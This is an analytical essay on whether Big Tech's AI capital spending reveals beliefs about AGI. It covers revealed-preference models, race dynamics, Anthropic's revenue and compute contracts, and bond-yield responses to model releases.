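Amodei's $52 trillion would require roughly a 60-fold jump from the level before the boom. The same spending could therefore come from executives who are sure AI is a good business, or from executives who see a one-in-fifteen chance of something like AGI and expect nothing otherwise. In the model, the chance applies to the coming year, because a company can expand a year after any jump. Real data centers take longer to build, so their owners have to consider the chance over several years.

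The timing of the spending gives some reason to suspect that companies are anticipating future gains. Companies catching up with a single past jump should spend most at the beginning and then slow down, but the five companies' spending rose by 51 percent in 2024, 69 percent in 2025 and a forecast 98 percent in 2026, although changes in the periods covered exaggerate the last increase. Wachter and Wachter point to shortages of chips and electricity, which could have delayed purchases that companies already wanted to make. The companies may also have become more optimistic each year as better models appeared. AI revenue has grown quickly, so it is unrealistic to assume that no jump has happened yet, but a mixture of past gains and hopes for the future fits the spending at least as well as past gains alone.

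### Does only AGI justify the investment?

In 2025, David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, reached a much stronger conclusion in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, writing that "nothing short of AGI" would be enough to justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. By then, companies were discussing data centers that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts.

Cahn and the Wachters mostly count different spending. The Wachters count what five companies spend through 2027. If each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year after running costs, the resulting $1,670 billion of capital has to earn about $670 billion a year. On the same assumptions, the capital the companies had in 2022 already earned about $250 billion, so AI has to add roughly $420 billion. If AI companies keep 20 percent of the value of the work their products do, and all work of that kind is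 worth $40 trillion a year, AI would have to take over somewhat more than 5 percent of it, plus enough to cover running costs, which is a lot of work but far less than AGI could do.

Building 250 gigawatts would cost about $10 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. At 40 cents a year for each dollar spent, the owners would need about $4 trillion a year. AI would have to do half of all knowledge work to bring in that much at the same 20 percent. The owners would need about $3 trillion a year if the capital lost 15 percent of its value annually instead of 25. Either way, Cahn's conclusion is reasonable for the largest proposals, because a system that did half the world's knowledge work would be close to AGI even if it fell short of the full definition.

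Cahn also thought Microsoft and Amazon were concentrating on getting customers to use existing models, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were borrowing and building on a scale that only the pursuit of AGI could explain. In the Wachters' data, Microsoft and Amazon account for half of the spending from 2024 to 2027, and Meta and Oracle for about a quarter. The rest is Alphabet's, and the data doesn't include CoreWeave. So even if Cahn was right about every company he named, most of the spending in the data doesn't have to be a bet on AGI.

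The two arguments also use different standards for success. The Wachters require a 15 percent return and expect earnings to catch up by about 2030. Cahn looks a decade ahead and doesn't give a required return, so a reader can't calculate how much ordinary revenue would change his mind. Some of his evidence is out of date. When he wrote, Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $5 billion a year, and he believed progress in AI models had tapered off. Anthropic now takes in more than three times that amount in a quarter, and progress has continued.

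A proposal is also weaker evidence than a purchase, because a company can announce a ten-year plan, build the first tenth and cancel the rest if demand is lower than expected. Announcing plans for 250 gigawatts may show that executives want the option to build that much, which is worth having even if they think AGI is unlikely.

### Collective optimism

Revealed preference can at best show what companies believe, and they may all be wrong. Wachter and Wachter make this point and cite the companies that laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. If today's companies have similarly overestimated AI, the calculation still measures their beliefs correctly, but the predicted growth won't happen.

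An audience member on the Capitol Forum call asked whether the model assumes that the investments are rational. Jessica Wachter agreed that it does, and defended the assumption by saying that America's largest companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past twenty years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that they had stayed large by buying competitors, and that almost everything Meta had tried on its own had failed, including the metaverse, its expensive virtual-reality project. His examples are selective, but they matter here because Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, so the company's budget may show what one very confident person believes.

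Wachter and Wachter find some reassurance in the history of American railroads. Companies expanded their track from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. The country later abandoned 63 percent of it, but only decades afterward, when cars and highways took the traffic, and GDP per person had nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The example shows that a country can gain from infrastructure it later abandons, but an investor in data centers wants to know whether the people who paid for the track earned a good return, which the example doesn't show.

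Jessica Wachter's test is whether the companies' earnings rise by roughly as much as their productivity, which should happen by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reported that sales at Amazon's cloud division rose 39 percent in the third quarter. At that rate, they would be 2.7 times as high in three years. But sales are easier to increase than earnings, and Amazon as a whole burned $7.6 billion of cash in the quarter. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, technologies that spread through the whole economy typically attract heavy investment before they produce any measurable productivity gain. Weak results in 2026 would therefore be inconclusive, but by 2030 this delay would no longer easily explain them.

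### A race to be first

Companies can also invest too much even when nobody is wrong about the technology. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on winner-take-all research races. In such a race, each company invests as if it might capture a disproportionate share of the market, and together they invest more than they would if they cooperated.

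Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion to the winner. If each thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning, each will spend up to $400 billion, and together they could spend $2 trillion. They may all be right about the value of the market, but the chances they give themselves add up to 200 percent. An economist who inferred the market's value from total spending would get twice the true figure. If each company correctly put its chance at 20 percent, the total would be no more than $1 trillion, though most of that would still pay for duplicate data centers.

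Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, says part of the boom comes from many companies investing heavily now because they hope to be in the first wave whose AI products customers adopt. Jessica Wachter also accepted that each company might expect to win while everybody else is "dead".

To see how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. The last column of the table comes from a different calculation, which assumes that the technology doesn't improve and the market stays the same size. It uses each company's share of 2022 spending as its starting market share and gives the share the company would have to expect to want as much equipment as it is buying.

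| Company | 2022 capex ($ billions) | 2024–2027 capex ($ billions) | Implied jump | Expected share of an unchanged market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times | 82% |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times | 49% |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times | 62% |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times | 56% |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times | 20% |

Even Amazon, which has the lowest figure, is investing as if its equipment had become twice as productive, so the 2.7 does not come from a single reckless company. The ranking is a poor measure of which company is most optimistic, because Amazon's 2022 figure includes warehouses and Oracle started from almost nothing. Meta, which Cahn thought was betting everything on AGI, has the second-lowest figure.

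But the check doesn't rule out a race for customers. A company that expects to take its rivals' customers wants more equipment even if the technology doesn't improve. Each share in the last column is possible on its own, but they add up to about 270 percent. In principle, companies expecting to win the same customers could alone explain all the spending.

Expected market shares that add up to more than 100 percent can't explain all of the spending, because the market is growing for everyone. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 percent, sales at Microsoft's Azure rose 48 percent, according to LaC News24, and Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled. The spending likely reflects a mixture of these expectations and more productive technology. For example, if the technology had become 1.8 times as productive and the companies' expected market shares added up to 150 percent, they would want the same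 2.7 times as much equipment.

Other motives can reduce spending. Cautious managers may invest too little, and a company with market power may hold back supply to keep prices high. In either case, the companies must expect an even larger jump than their spending suggests. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes the method as a good measure of AI companies' beliefs but notes that it depends on assumptions about market power and the probability of further booms. Nobody has measured these biases well enough to say whether they cancel out.

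### The fear of falling behind

Executives have often described their spending as insurance. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could use surplus equipment elsewhere in its business. Zuckerberg argued similarly in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would be worse off if superintelligence arrived in three years and the company had built on a five-year timeline.

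An executive can reason this way without expecting AGI. Suppose a company that builds a $100 billion data center would lose $60 billion if strong demand failed to appear, because it could recover the other $40 billion by serving ordinary customers. If it didn't build and the demand did appear, it would miss out on $300 billion of profit. Building is the better choice whenever the chance of strong demand is above 60 ÷ (60 + 300), or about 17 percent. An outsider might take the construction as a sign of confidence even if the company's executives thought the demand would probably never come.

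Zuckerberg's version does reveal something about his beliefs about AGI, because his calculation depends on when superintelligence arrives. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends his budget by pointing to demand for cloud capacity, and Asianet Newsable quotes him as seeing a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns". A dollar of Meta's spending is therefore better evidence of a belief in early superintelligence than a dollar of Amazon's.

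Amodei shows that strong belief doesn't always lead to the highest possible spending. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that a laboratory must commit to computing power well before it knows its revenue. If it buys enough for very rapid growth and the growth comes even a year late, it could go bankrupt. Suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion a year, expects $500 billion next year and orders $400 billion of computing power. If revenue reaches only $150 billion, it can't pay, even if the $500 billion would have arrived a year later.

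Anthropic therefore has reason to buy less computing than Amodei's forecast might justify. Amazon or Microsoft could survive buying too much because they have other profits. A company's spending reflects how much it can afford to lose as well as what it believes, and the companies that believe most strongly in AGI often have the least money to fall back on.

### What shareholders believe

The five companies' budgets show at most what their executives think. Shareholders' beliefs affect share prices, which Wachter and Wachter use to estimate how often jumps will occur after 2030. In May 2026, the dividends of the S&P 500 companies came to 1.06 percent of their share prices. If investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 2.7-fold jump adds 169 percent, so a 4 percent chance of such a jump each year, or about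 one every 25 years, would produce that growth on average.

This is a rough measure of what shareholders believe about AI. It counts all the growth investors expect from the stock market as AI growth, including growth at food and insurance companies. It also ignores the cash companies return through share buybacks. If buybacks added 1.5 percent of share prices to the dividends, expected growth would fall to about 5.4 percent, and the annual chance of a jump would fall to about 3 percent. Subtracting the growth expected without AI would lower that chance further.

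Surveys are more direct. Bank of America asks fund managers every month whether companies are investing too much.

| Survey | Companies are overinvesting | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Reported as a majority | 53% say AI stocks are in a bubble |
| February 2026 | 35%, a record | 20% want more capital spending |
| November 2026 | 38%, a record | 16% want more capital spending, and 52% expect a big cloud company to announce a cut within six months |

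Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reports the 2025 answers, and Dagens' *Wall Street alarm bells ring over surging AI spending* reports the February answers. The 2025 majority can't be on the same scale as the later records of 35 and 38 percent, because a majority is higher than both. The records are probably net balances, meaning the share who think companies are investing too much minus the share who think they are investing too little. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* calls the November 2026 figure of 38 percent a net figure, though CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* describes it simply as 38 percent of investors. If it is a net figure, at least 38 percent think companies are overinvesting, and probably more. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 16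 percent want more capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

Fund managers seem less pessimistic in how they invest than in how they answer surveys. In February, when a record proportion complained about overinvestment, Cyprus Mail's *Investors warn of overinvestment as market sentiment stays bullish* (2026) reported that managers still held far more shares than usual. In November, managers holding more technology stock than their benchmarks still outnumbered those holding less, but the gap fell from 37 to 12 percentage points, the steepest monthly drop since 2006. Some may like technology companies' existing businesses enough to tolerate the spending, and others may hope to sell before prices fall.

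The survey has no question about AGI, and a manager who expects AGI soon could still say that companies are overinvesting. If five companies build for the same customers, AI can succeed while most of its owners earn poor returns. Mint's *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise* reported that nearly two-thirds of investors in Bank of America's August survey wanted clearer evidence that AI was making money before they would buy more AI-related shares. Investors counting on AGI to repay them would have less reason to wait for that evidence.

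## Which of investors' reasons would also change an AGI forecast?

Investors can lose confidence in AI companies without changing their beliefs about AI, and a later AGI forecast need not give anyone a reason to sell shares. One way to find the reasons the two groups share is to ask, for each reason for investing, whether companies would spend less and forecasters would expect AGI later if that reason alone weakened. Nobody can run that experiment, so the answers below are judgments based on how companies pay for computing and what investors and forecasters say they look at.

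| What weakens | Would spending fall? | Would AGI forecasts move later? | Whose reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stops falling as scaling laws predict | Yes, mainly on the largest training runs | Yes, but less if other methods keep working | Shared |
| Benchmark scores and time horizons stall | Yes, after a delay | Yes, probably more than for any other reason | Shared |
| Revenue growth slows | Yes | Yes, if the forecast uses revenue | Shared |
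| Laboratory leaders stop predicting early AGI | Somewhat, mostly at the laboratories | Yes | Shared |
| Supplies of chips or power run short | Some of it is delayed, though higher prices can raise the bill | Yes, because computing power arrives later | Shared |
| AI sellers can charge less for the work AI does | Yes | Only if developers can afford much less computing | Investors only |
| Companies stop racing each other | Yes | Only if developers buy much less computing | Investors only |
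| Interest rates rise or credit tightens | Yes | Only if developers can afford much less computing | Investors only |
| Robots improve more slowly than expected | Very little, outside robotics companies | Yes, if the definition of AGI includes physical work | Forecasters only |

The reasons marked "investors only" are not evidence about AI itself, but they can still delay AGI if developers end up with less computing power.

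### Test results and leaders' predictions

Forecasters depend on test results more than investors do. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a month of skilled work in about 14 months, while at eight months it would take more than two years. A forecaster would have to respond to such a slowdown, but an investor in programming tools might not, because customers already pay for help with tasks that take hours.

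If scaling laws failed, companies would have more reason to cut research than any other spending. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that at least 66 percent of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. If Anthropic lost faith in bigger training runs, it could therefore cut research and earn large profits from its existing models until a rival offered something better. Forecasters would change their AGI dates too, but by less than they would have in 2022, because developers can now also improve models through reasoning training.

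Leaders' predictions are a harder case, because a leader's choice not to predict AGI soon can be more informative than a prediction. In the earlier example, hearing a laboratory head say that AGI is near raised a forecaster's probability from 30 to 39 percent. With the same numbers, learning that a laboratory head could have made the prediction but chose not to would lower it from 30 to about 10 percent. Staying silent makes it harder to raise money, so few leaders would do it without a reason.

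Anthropic has also made a prediction that outsiders may soon be able to check. In a new passage in its November 2 filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", the point at which its safety policy imposes extra rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If AI is speeding up AI research that much, both forecasters and shareholders should want to know. If Anthropic still hasn't met the definition after a year, both should take its next prediction of this kind less seriously.

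### What revenue shows

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is useful enough to pay for, and it can justify an investment whether or not AGI arrives. Anthropic's revenue, for example, has grown very fast.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | – |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Twelvefold in a year |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% in a quarter |
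| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% in a quarter |

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the 2025 figure and the growth rate from which the 2024 figure can be calculated. Rijo reports the later quarters, and subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total gives the first-quarter figure. Anthropic took in more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

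The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three anchors for its forecasts. An anchor is a simple calculation that gives a forecaster a starting date to adjust. For a revenue anchor, the forecaster picks an amount of revenue so large that only something like AGI could earn it, assumes a growth rate, and works out when revenue would get there. Two possible thresholds are the $4 trillion and $10 trillion a year that sellers would collect if AI did half of all knowledge work and they charged 20 or 50 percent of its value. Starting from Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, revenue would reach them in these years:

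| Growth in revenue | $4 trillion a year | $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | 2029 | 2029 |
| Tripling every year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Doubling every year | 2032 | 2033 |
| 50% a year | 2036 | 2038 |

The growth rate matters far more than the threshold. Making the threshold two and a half times as high adds two years at most, while slower growth can add nine. Growth is also harder to predict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, quotes Anthropic as telling investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Anyone who extends the third quarter's rate to 2029 is therefore more optimistic than Anthropic is in its own share offering.

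The same slowdown would hurt an investor much more than it would change an AGI forecast. Suppose a forecaster averages three anchors with equal weight, and growth falls from tripling every year to 50 percent a year. The revenue anchor moves from 2030 to 2036, but if the other two don't change, the average moves by only about two years. PitchBook's calculation, scaled up to the offer price, implies that shareholders paid for revenue of $540–700 billion in 2030. With growth of 50 percent, Anthropic would take in roughly $325 billion that year, about half as much.

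Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts for new models and discounts for customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The lower prices did not mean the models had become worse. Customers also wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, so some of the missing growth reflects a shortage of chips, and some may have gone to competitors. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that Anthropic had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra had impressed people. A forecaster can account for sales lost to competitors by adding up the whole industry's revenue, but those losses still hurt an Anthropic shareholder.

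Revenue can also mislead in the other direction. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that Anthropic warned its recent growth might partly reflect early adoption, and that five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That increase is hard to explain by curiosity alone, and it supports the view that these customers now use the models for much more of their work.

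A laboratory close to AGI might report disappointing sales because it reserved its best model for internal use and used its chips to speed up research instead of serving customers. Investors who judged it only by revenue would sell, while forecasters with better information would move their AGI dates earlier.

### Promises that outlast the news

A forecaster can change a date the day a disappointing model comes out. A laboratory that has signed a ten-year computing contract can't respond so quickly. By November 10, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, as Observer reported, and some payments run to 2045. These are the largest contracts for which the terms are public:

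| Supplier | Amount | Lasts until | When can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
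| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After a similar breach, or if Nscale misses its targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda can't lease a site in time; otherwise after a breach or missed deadlines |

Tom's Hardware compiled the terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the updated amount for Google. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum, Google and Amazon can charge it for the difference. Much of the rest of the $900.9 billion is for Anthropic Direct, a program in which the company leases data centers from partners who find the land and power. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips delivered between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its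 table of commitments because the payments depend on how much capacity arrives (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

No complete count is available of how much of Anthropic's latest total of computing commitments it could cancel. In September, Reuters put an earlier total at $518 billion or more and reported that, for about 80 percent of it, Anthropic either couldn't cancel or would owe the money even if it didn't use the computing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that later totals count different things.

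Bad news would therefore appear first in the SpaceX contract. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the agreements would end around late April and late June 2027 if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could. At full capacity, they cost $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. Sean calculates that the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year, so Anthropic could cut its compute spending considerably by ending the SpaceX contract alone.

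But canceling the contract might not delay AGI. SpaceX would still own the chips, and could rent them to another laboratory or use them to train its own models. After an unconfirmed account of an analysts' meeting suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. A forecaster who saw Anthropic's spending fall by $37 billion a year would have to find out who was using the chips before changing the predicted date of AGI.

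Because companies commit to spending in advance, their current spending also reflects old beliefs. Anthropic attributes its improving revenue per dollar of computing partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of the computing it used in mid-2026 therefore reflects decisions it made in 2025, when it brought in less revenue all year than it now does in a month. A forecaster who treats the 2027 bill as new evidence about AI would mostly be learning what executives thought in 2025 and 2026.

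Anthropic could keep meeting its spending commitments for a while even if customers left. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised about $105 billion in November by selling new shares to the public and its partners. Together, these would cover the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 more than three times over. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that $447.5 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030, so the payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year after September 2027. Anthropic would probably keep most of this spending through one bad year, but several bad years could force it to renegotiate or default.

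Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Revenue would therefore fall within weeks of bad news, while the computing bill would take years to come down. During those years, developers would still have the chips that investors had already paid for, so a fall in AI shares might not mean slower progress.

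### Interest rates, credit and supply

Higher interest rates can make a data center a bad investment even if AI improves as expected. Rates were a concern when Anthropic went public. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* described soaring bond yields, expectations of further rate increases and a lull in other share offerings.

A moderate increase in the return investors require would barely affect the date of AGI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, raising the required return from 15 to 17 percent cuts the amount of equipment companies want by about 7 percent. If training compute fell by the same proportion but still grew fivefold a year, it would reach any given level a little over two weeks later. But if credit became so scarce that compute only doubled each year, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 2.9. A forecaster who expected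 AGI to require that much would have to push the date back by almost four years.

Weaker borrowers would run out of money first. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range despite the higher rates. But Eshaan Lazarus, founder of the brokerage 021 Trade, told NDTV that recent offerings by Firmus and Nscale, which rent out computing power, had failed or been scaled back. Nscale is supposed to provide Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of capacity. Anthropic has warned investors that it could lose contracted capacity if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips. Tight credit can therefore delay a laboratory's training runs even when the laboratory has plenty of cash.

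A shortage of chips or power also delays computing, but it doesn't always reduce spending. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that it cost significantly more than computing under multi-year contracts. The company's total computing bill rose by 77 percent, while revenue rose by 47 percent. Part of the increase in the bill came from higher prices, so it would have been a mistake to read it as growing confidence in AI. If such a shortage got worse, spending could rise even though AGI would take longer to reach.

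Power can be as hard to obtain as chips. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, although Reuters couldn't verify the report. In June, federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Faster connections would bring AGI forward a little, and investors would spend more because their data centers would start earning sooner.

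### When the price of the work matters

The value of human labor matters to investors but should hardly affect an AGI forecast. If sellers could charge only a quarter as much for AI's work, many data centers would no longer be worth building, but the AI would be just as capable. The exception is when AGI is defined by money, as in the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted.

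Under other definitions, an AGI forecast can change for reasons that don't affect investors. On Metaculus in July 2026, the forecast for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, and the forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The second question has several extra requirements, including a robot that can assemble a model car. If robots turned out to have clumsier hands than expected, only the 2032 forecast should change, and an investor in a company that sells legal research or computer code would have no reason to care.

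Wording can have an even larger effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, framing the question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. No company would change its budget because of how a survey question was worded.

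### The reasons they give

Investors who commented on Anthropic's share sale mostly talked about money and competition. In *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, said the valuation was too high given the unknowns about "moats" (lasting advantages over competitors) and the size of the market. Two principals at the venture firm Neostellar told Reuters they would watch when Anthropic's capacity became available, when payments began and how revenue grew relative to those payments. An AGI forecaster could use the information about capacity and revenue, but would learn little from the strength of Anthropic's moat. Strong competition is bad for Anthropic's shareholders but may well speed up AI progress.

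Forecasters give different reasons from investors. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, name three inputs with predictive value: trends in computing power, capital investment and scaling laws. They also suggest events that should make people reconsider a late date for AGI, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research, either of which could happen without a company making a profit.

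Investors' and forecasters' reasons overlap most on computing power. Shareholders see $900.9 billion of commitments mainly as a cost, while forecasters treat the same figure as a sign of future training runs. Sarma and colleagues also treat capital investment as a signal in its own right, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That description is fair, but many of those bets are on cloud customers, market share or cheap credit. A forecaster who changes the predicted date whenever investment rises is therefore also responding to interest rates and company rivalries, which are not evidence of how close AGI is.

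## Have spending and AGI forecasts moved together?

If investors and forecasters respond to the same evidence, both should react to a surprising new model within days or weeks. Capital expenditure is a poor measure of this reaction, because companies report it only quarterly and commit to much of it long in advance. Bond prices are a better measure because they change daily, and economists have compared them with AGI forecasts around dozens of model releases.

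### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond prices moved when laboratories released major AI models. They chose government bonds because AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret. Nvidia's shares, for example, can rise because people expect it to sell more chips. A Treasury bond pays the same amount whichever AI companies succeed, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value future money relative to money now. That should change if they come to think AI may transform the economy. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, and it falls when the price rises.

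The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. To judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of progress, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of the date of the "first general AI system", a single system that can pass a tough Turing test, handle robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13.

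On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, a 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price by about 2 percent. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi think information may have leaked, because outside testers had early access to some of the models.

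Many other things moved bond yields in those three years, so the researchers ran two tests of whether the pattern could be chance. In one, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and counted how often yields changed as much around those dates. In the other, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The second test doesn't assume that laboratories release models at random times, but it leaves out releases after early July 2025. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no connection with yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

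| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

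Yields changed significantly at the 5 percent level in three of the four tests around releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, and in none of the tests around other releases. That alone doesn't prove the two groups of releases differ, since the smaller group might show the same effect less clearly. A better check is whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast AGI date forward most.

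Andrews and Farboodi measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Over the shorter window, it was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries, 0.59 for twenty-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlations were only 0.15, 0.17 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.441, so chance could easily explain them. The shorter-window result is probably weaker than it looks, because the rank test counts each release as a separate observation. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, some only days apart, and releases that close together share almost the same bond prices and forecasts. The main analysis does adjust for this overlap.

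Yields still fell around the good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, although the result was no longer statistically significant for some combinations. Dropping dates is a useful check because GPT-4 was released in March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank moved bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. Long-term bond yields also fell by a statistically significant amount after they adjusted for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

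Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500, the prices most closely tied to AI spending, responded much less. They mostly behaved as they did around random dates, whichever way the AGI forecast moved. Shareholders may have expected the releases, or investors in different companies may have drawn opposite conclusions. The best evidence that a financial market moves with AGI forecasts comes from an asset whose payments don't rise if AI succeeds.

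### Why yields should have risen

The direction of the change is puzzling, because the standard theory predicts that yields should rise when AGI gets closer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, developed the argument. People who expect AI to make them much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and some will want to borrow and spend part of the money now. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. With less saving and more borrowing, lenders can charge more. In a simplified version of the theory,

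real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty

An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The factor of 2 is a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If people expected growth to rise by one percentage point a year, the interest rate would rise by two points. An extra 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would add one point.

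When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument, they observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. More than three years later, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

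Low interest rates fit the view that investors don't expect AGI, but it is harder to explain why yields fall when AGI forecasts move earlier. Taken literally, the theory implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the cut in expected growth adds up to 1.47 points, nearly three-quarters of a normal 2 percent growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the theory's assumptions implausible.

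They ruled out the possibility that investors had only become less worried about extinction. In that case, ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries due on the same date should have risen in price by the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. But for bonds of about nine years or longer, ordinary Treasuries rose more. Greater uncertainty, which can make people save more as a precaution, also seemed to play little part.

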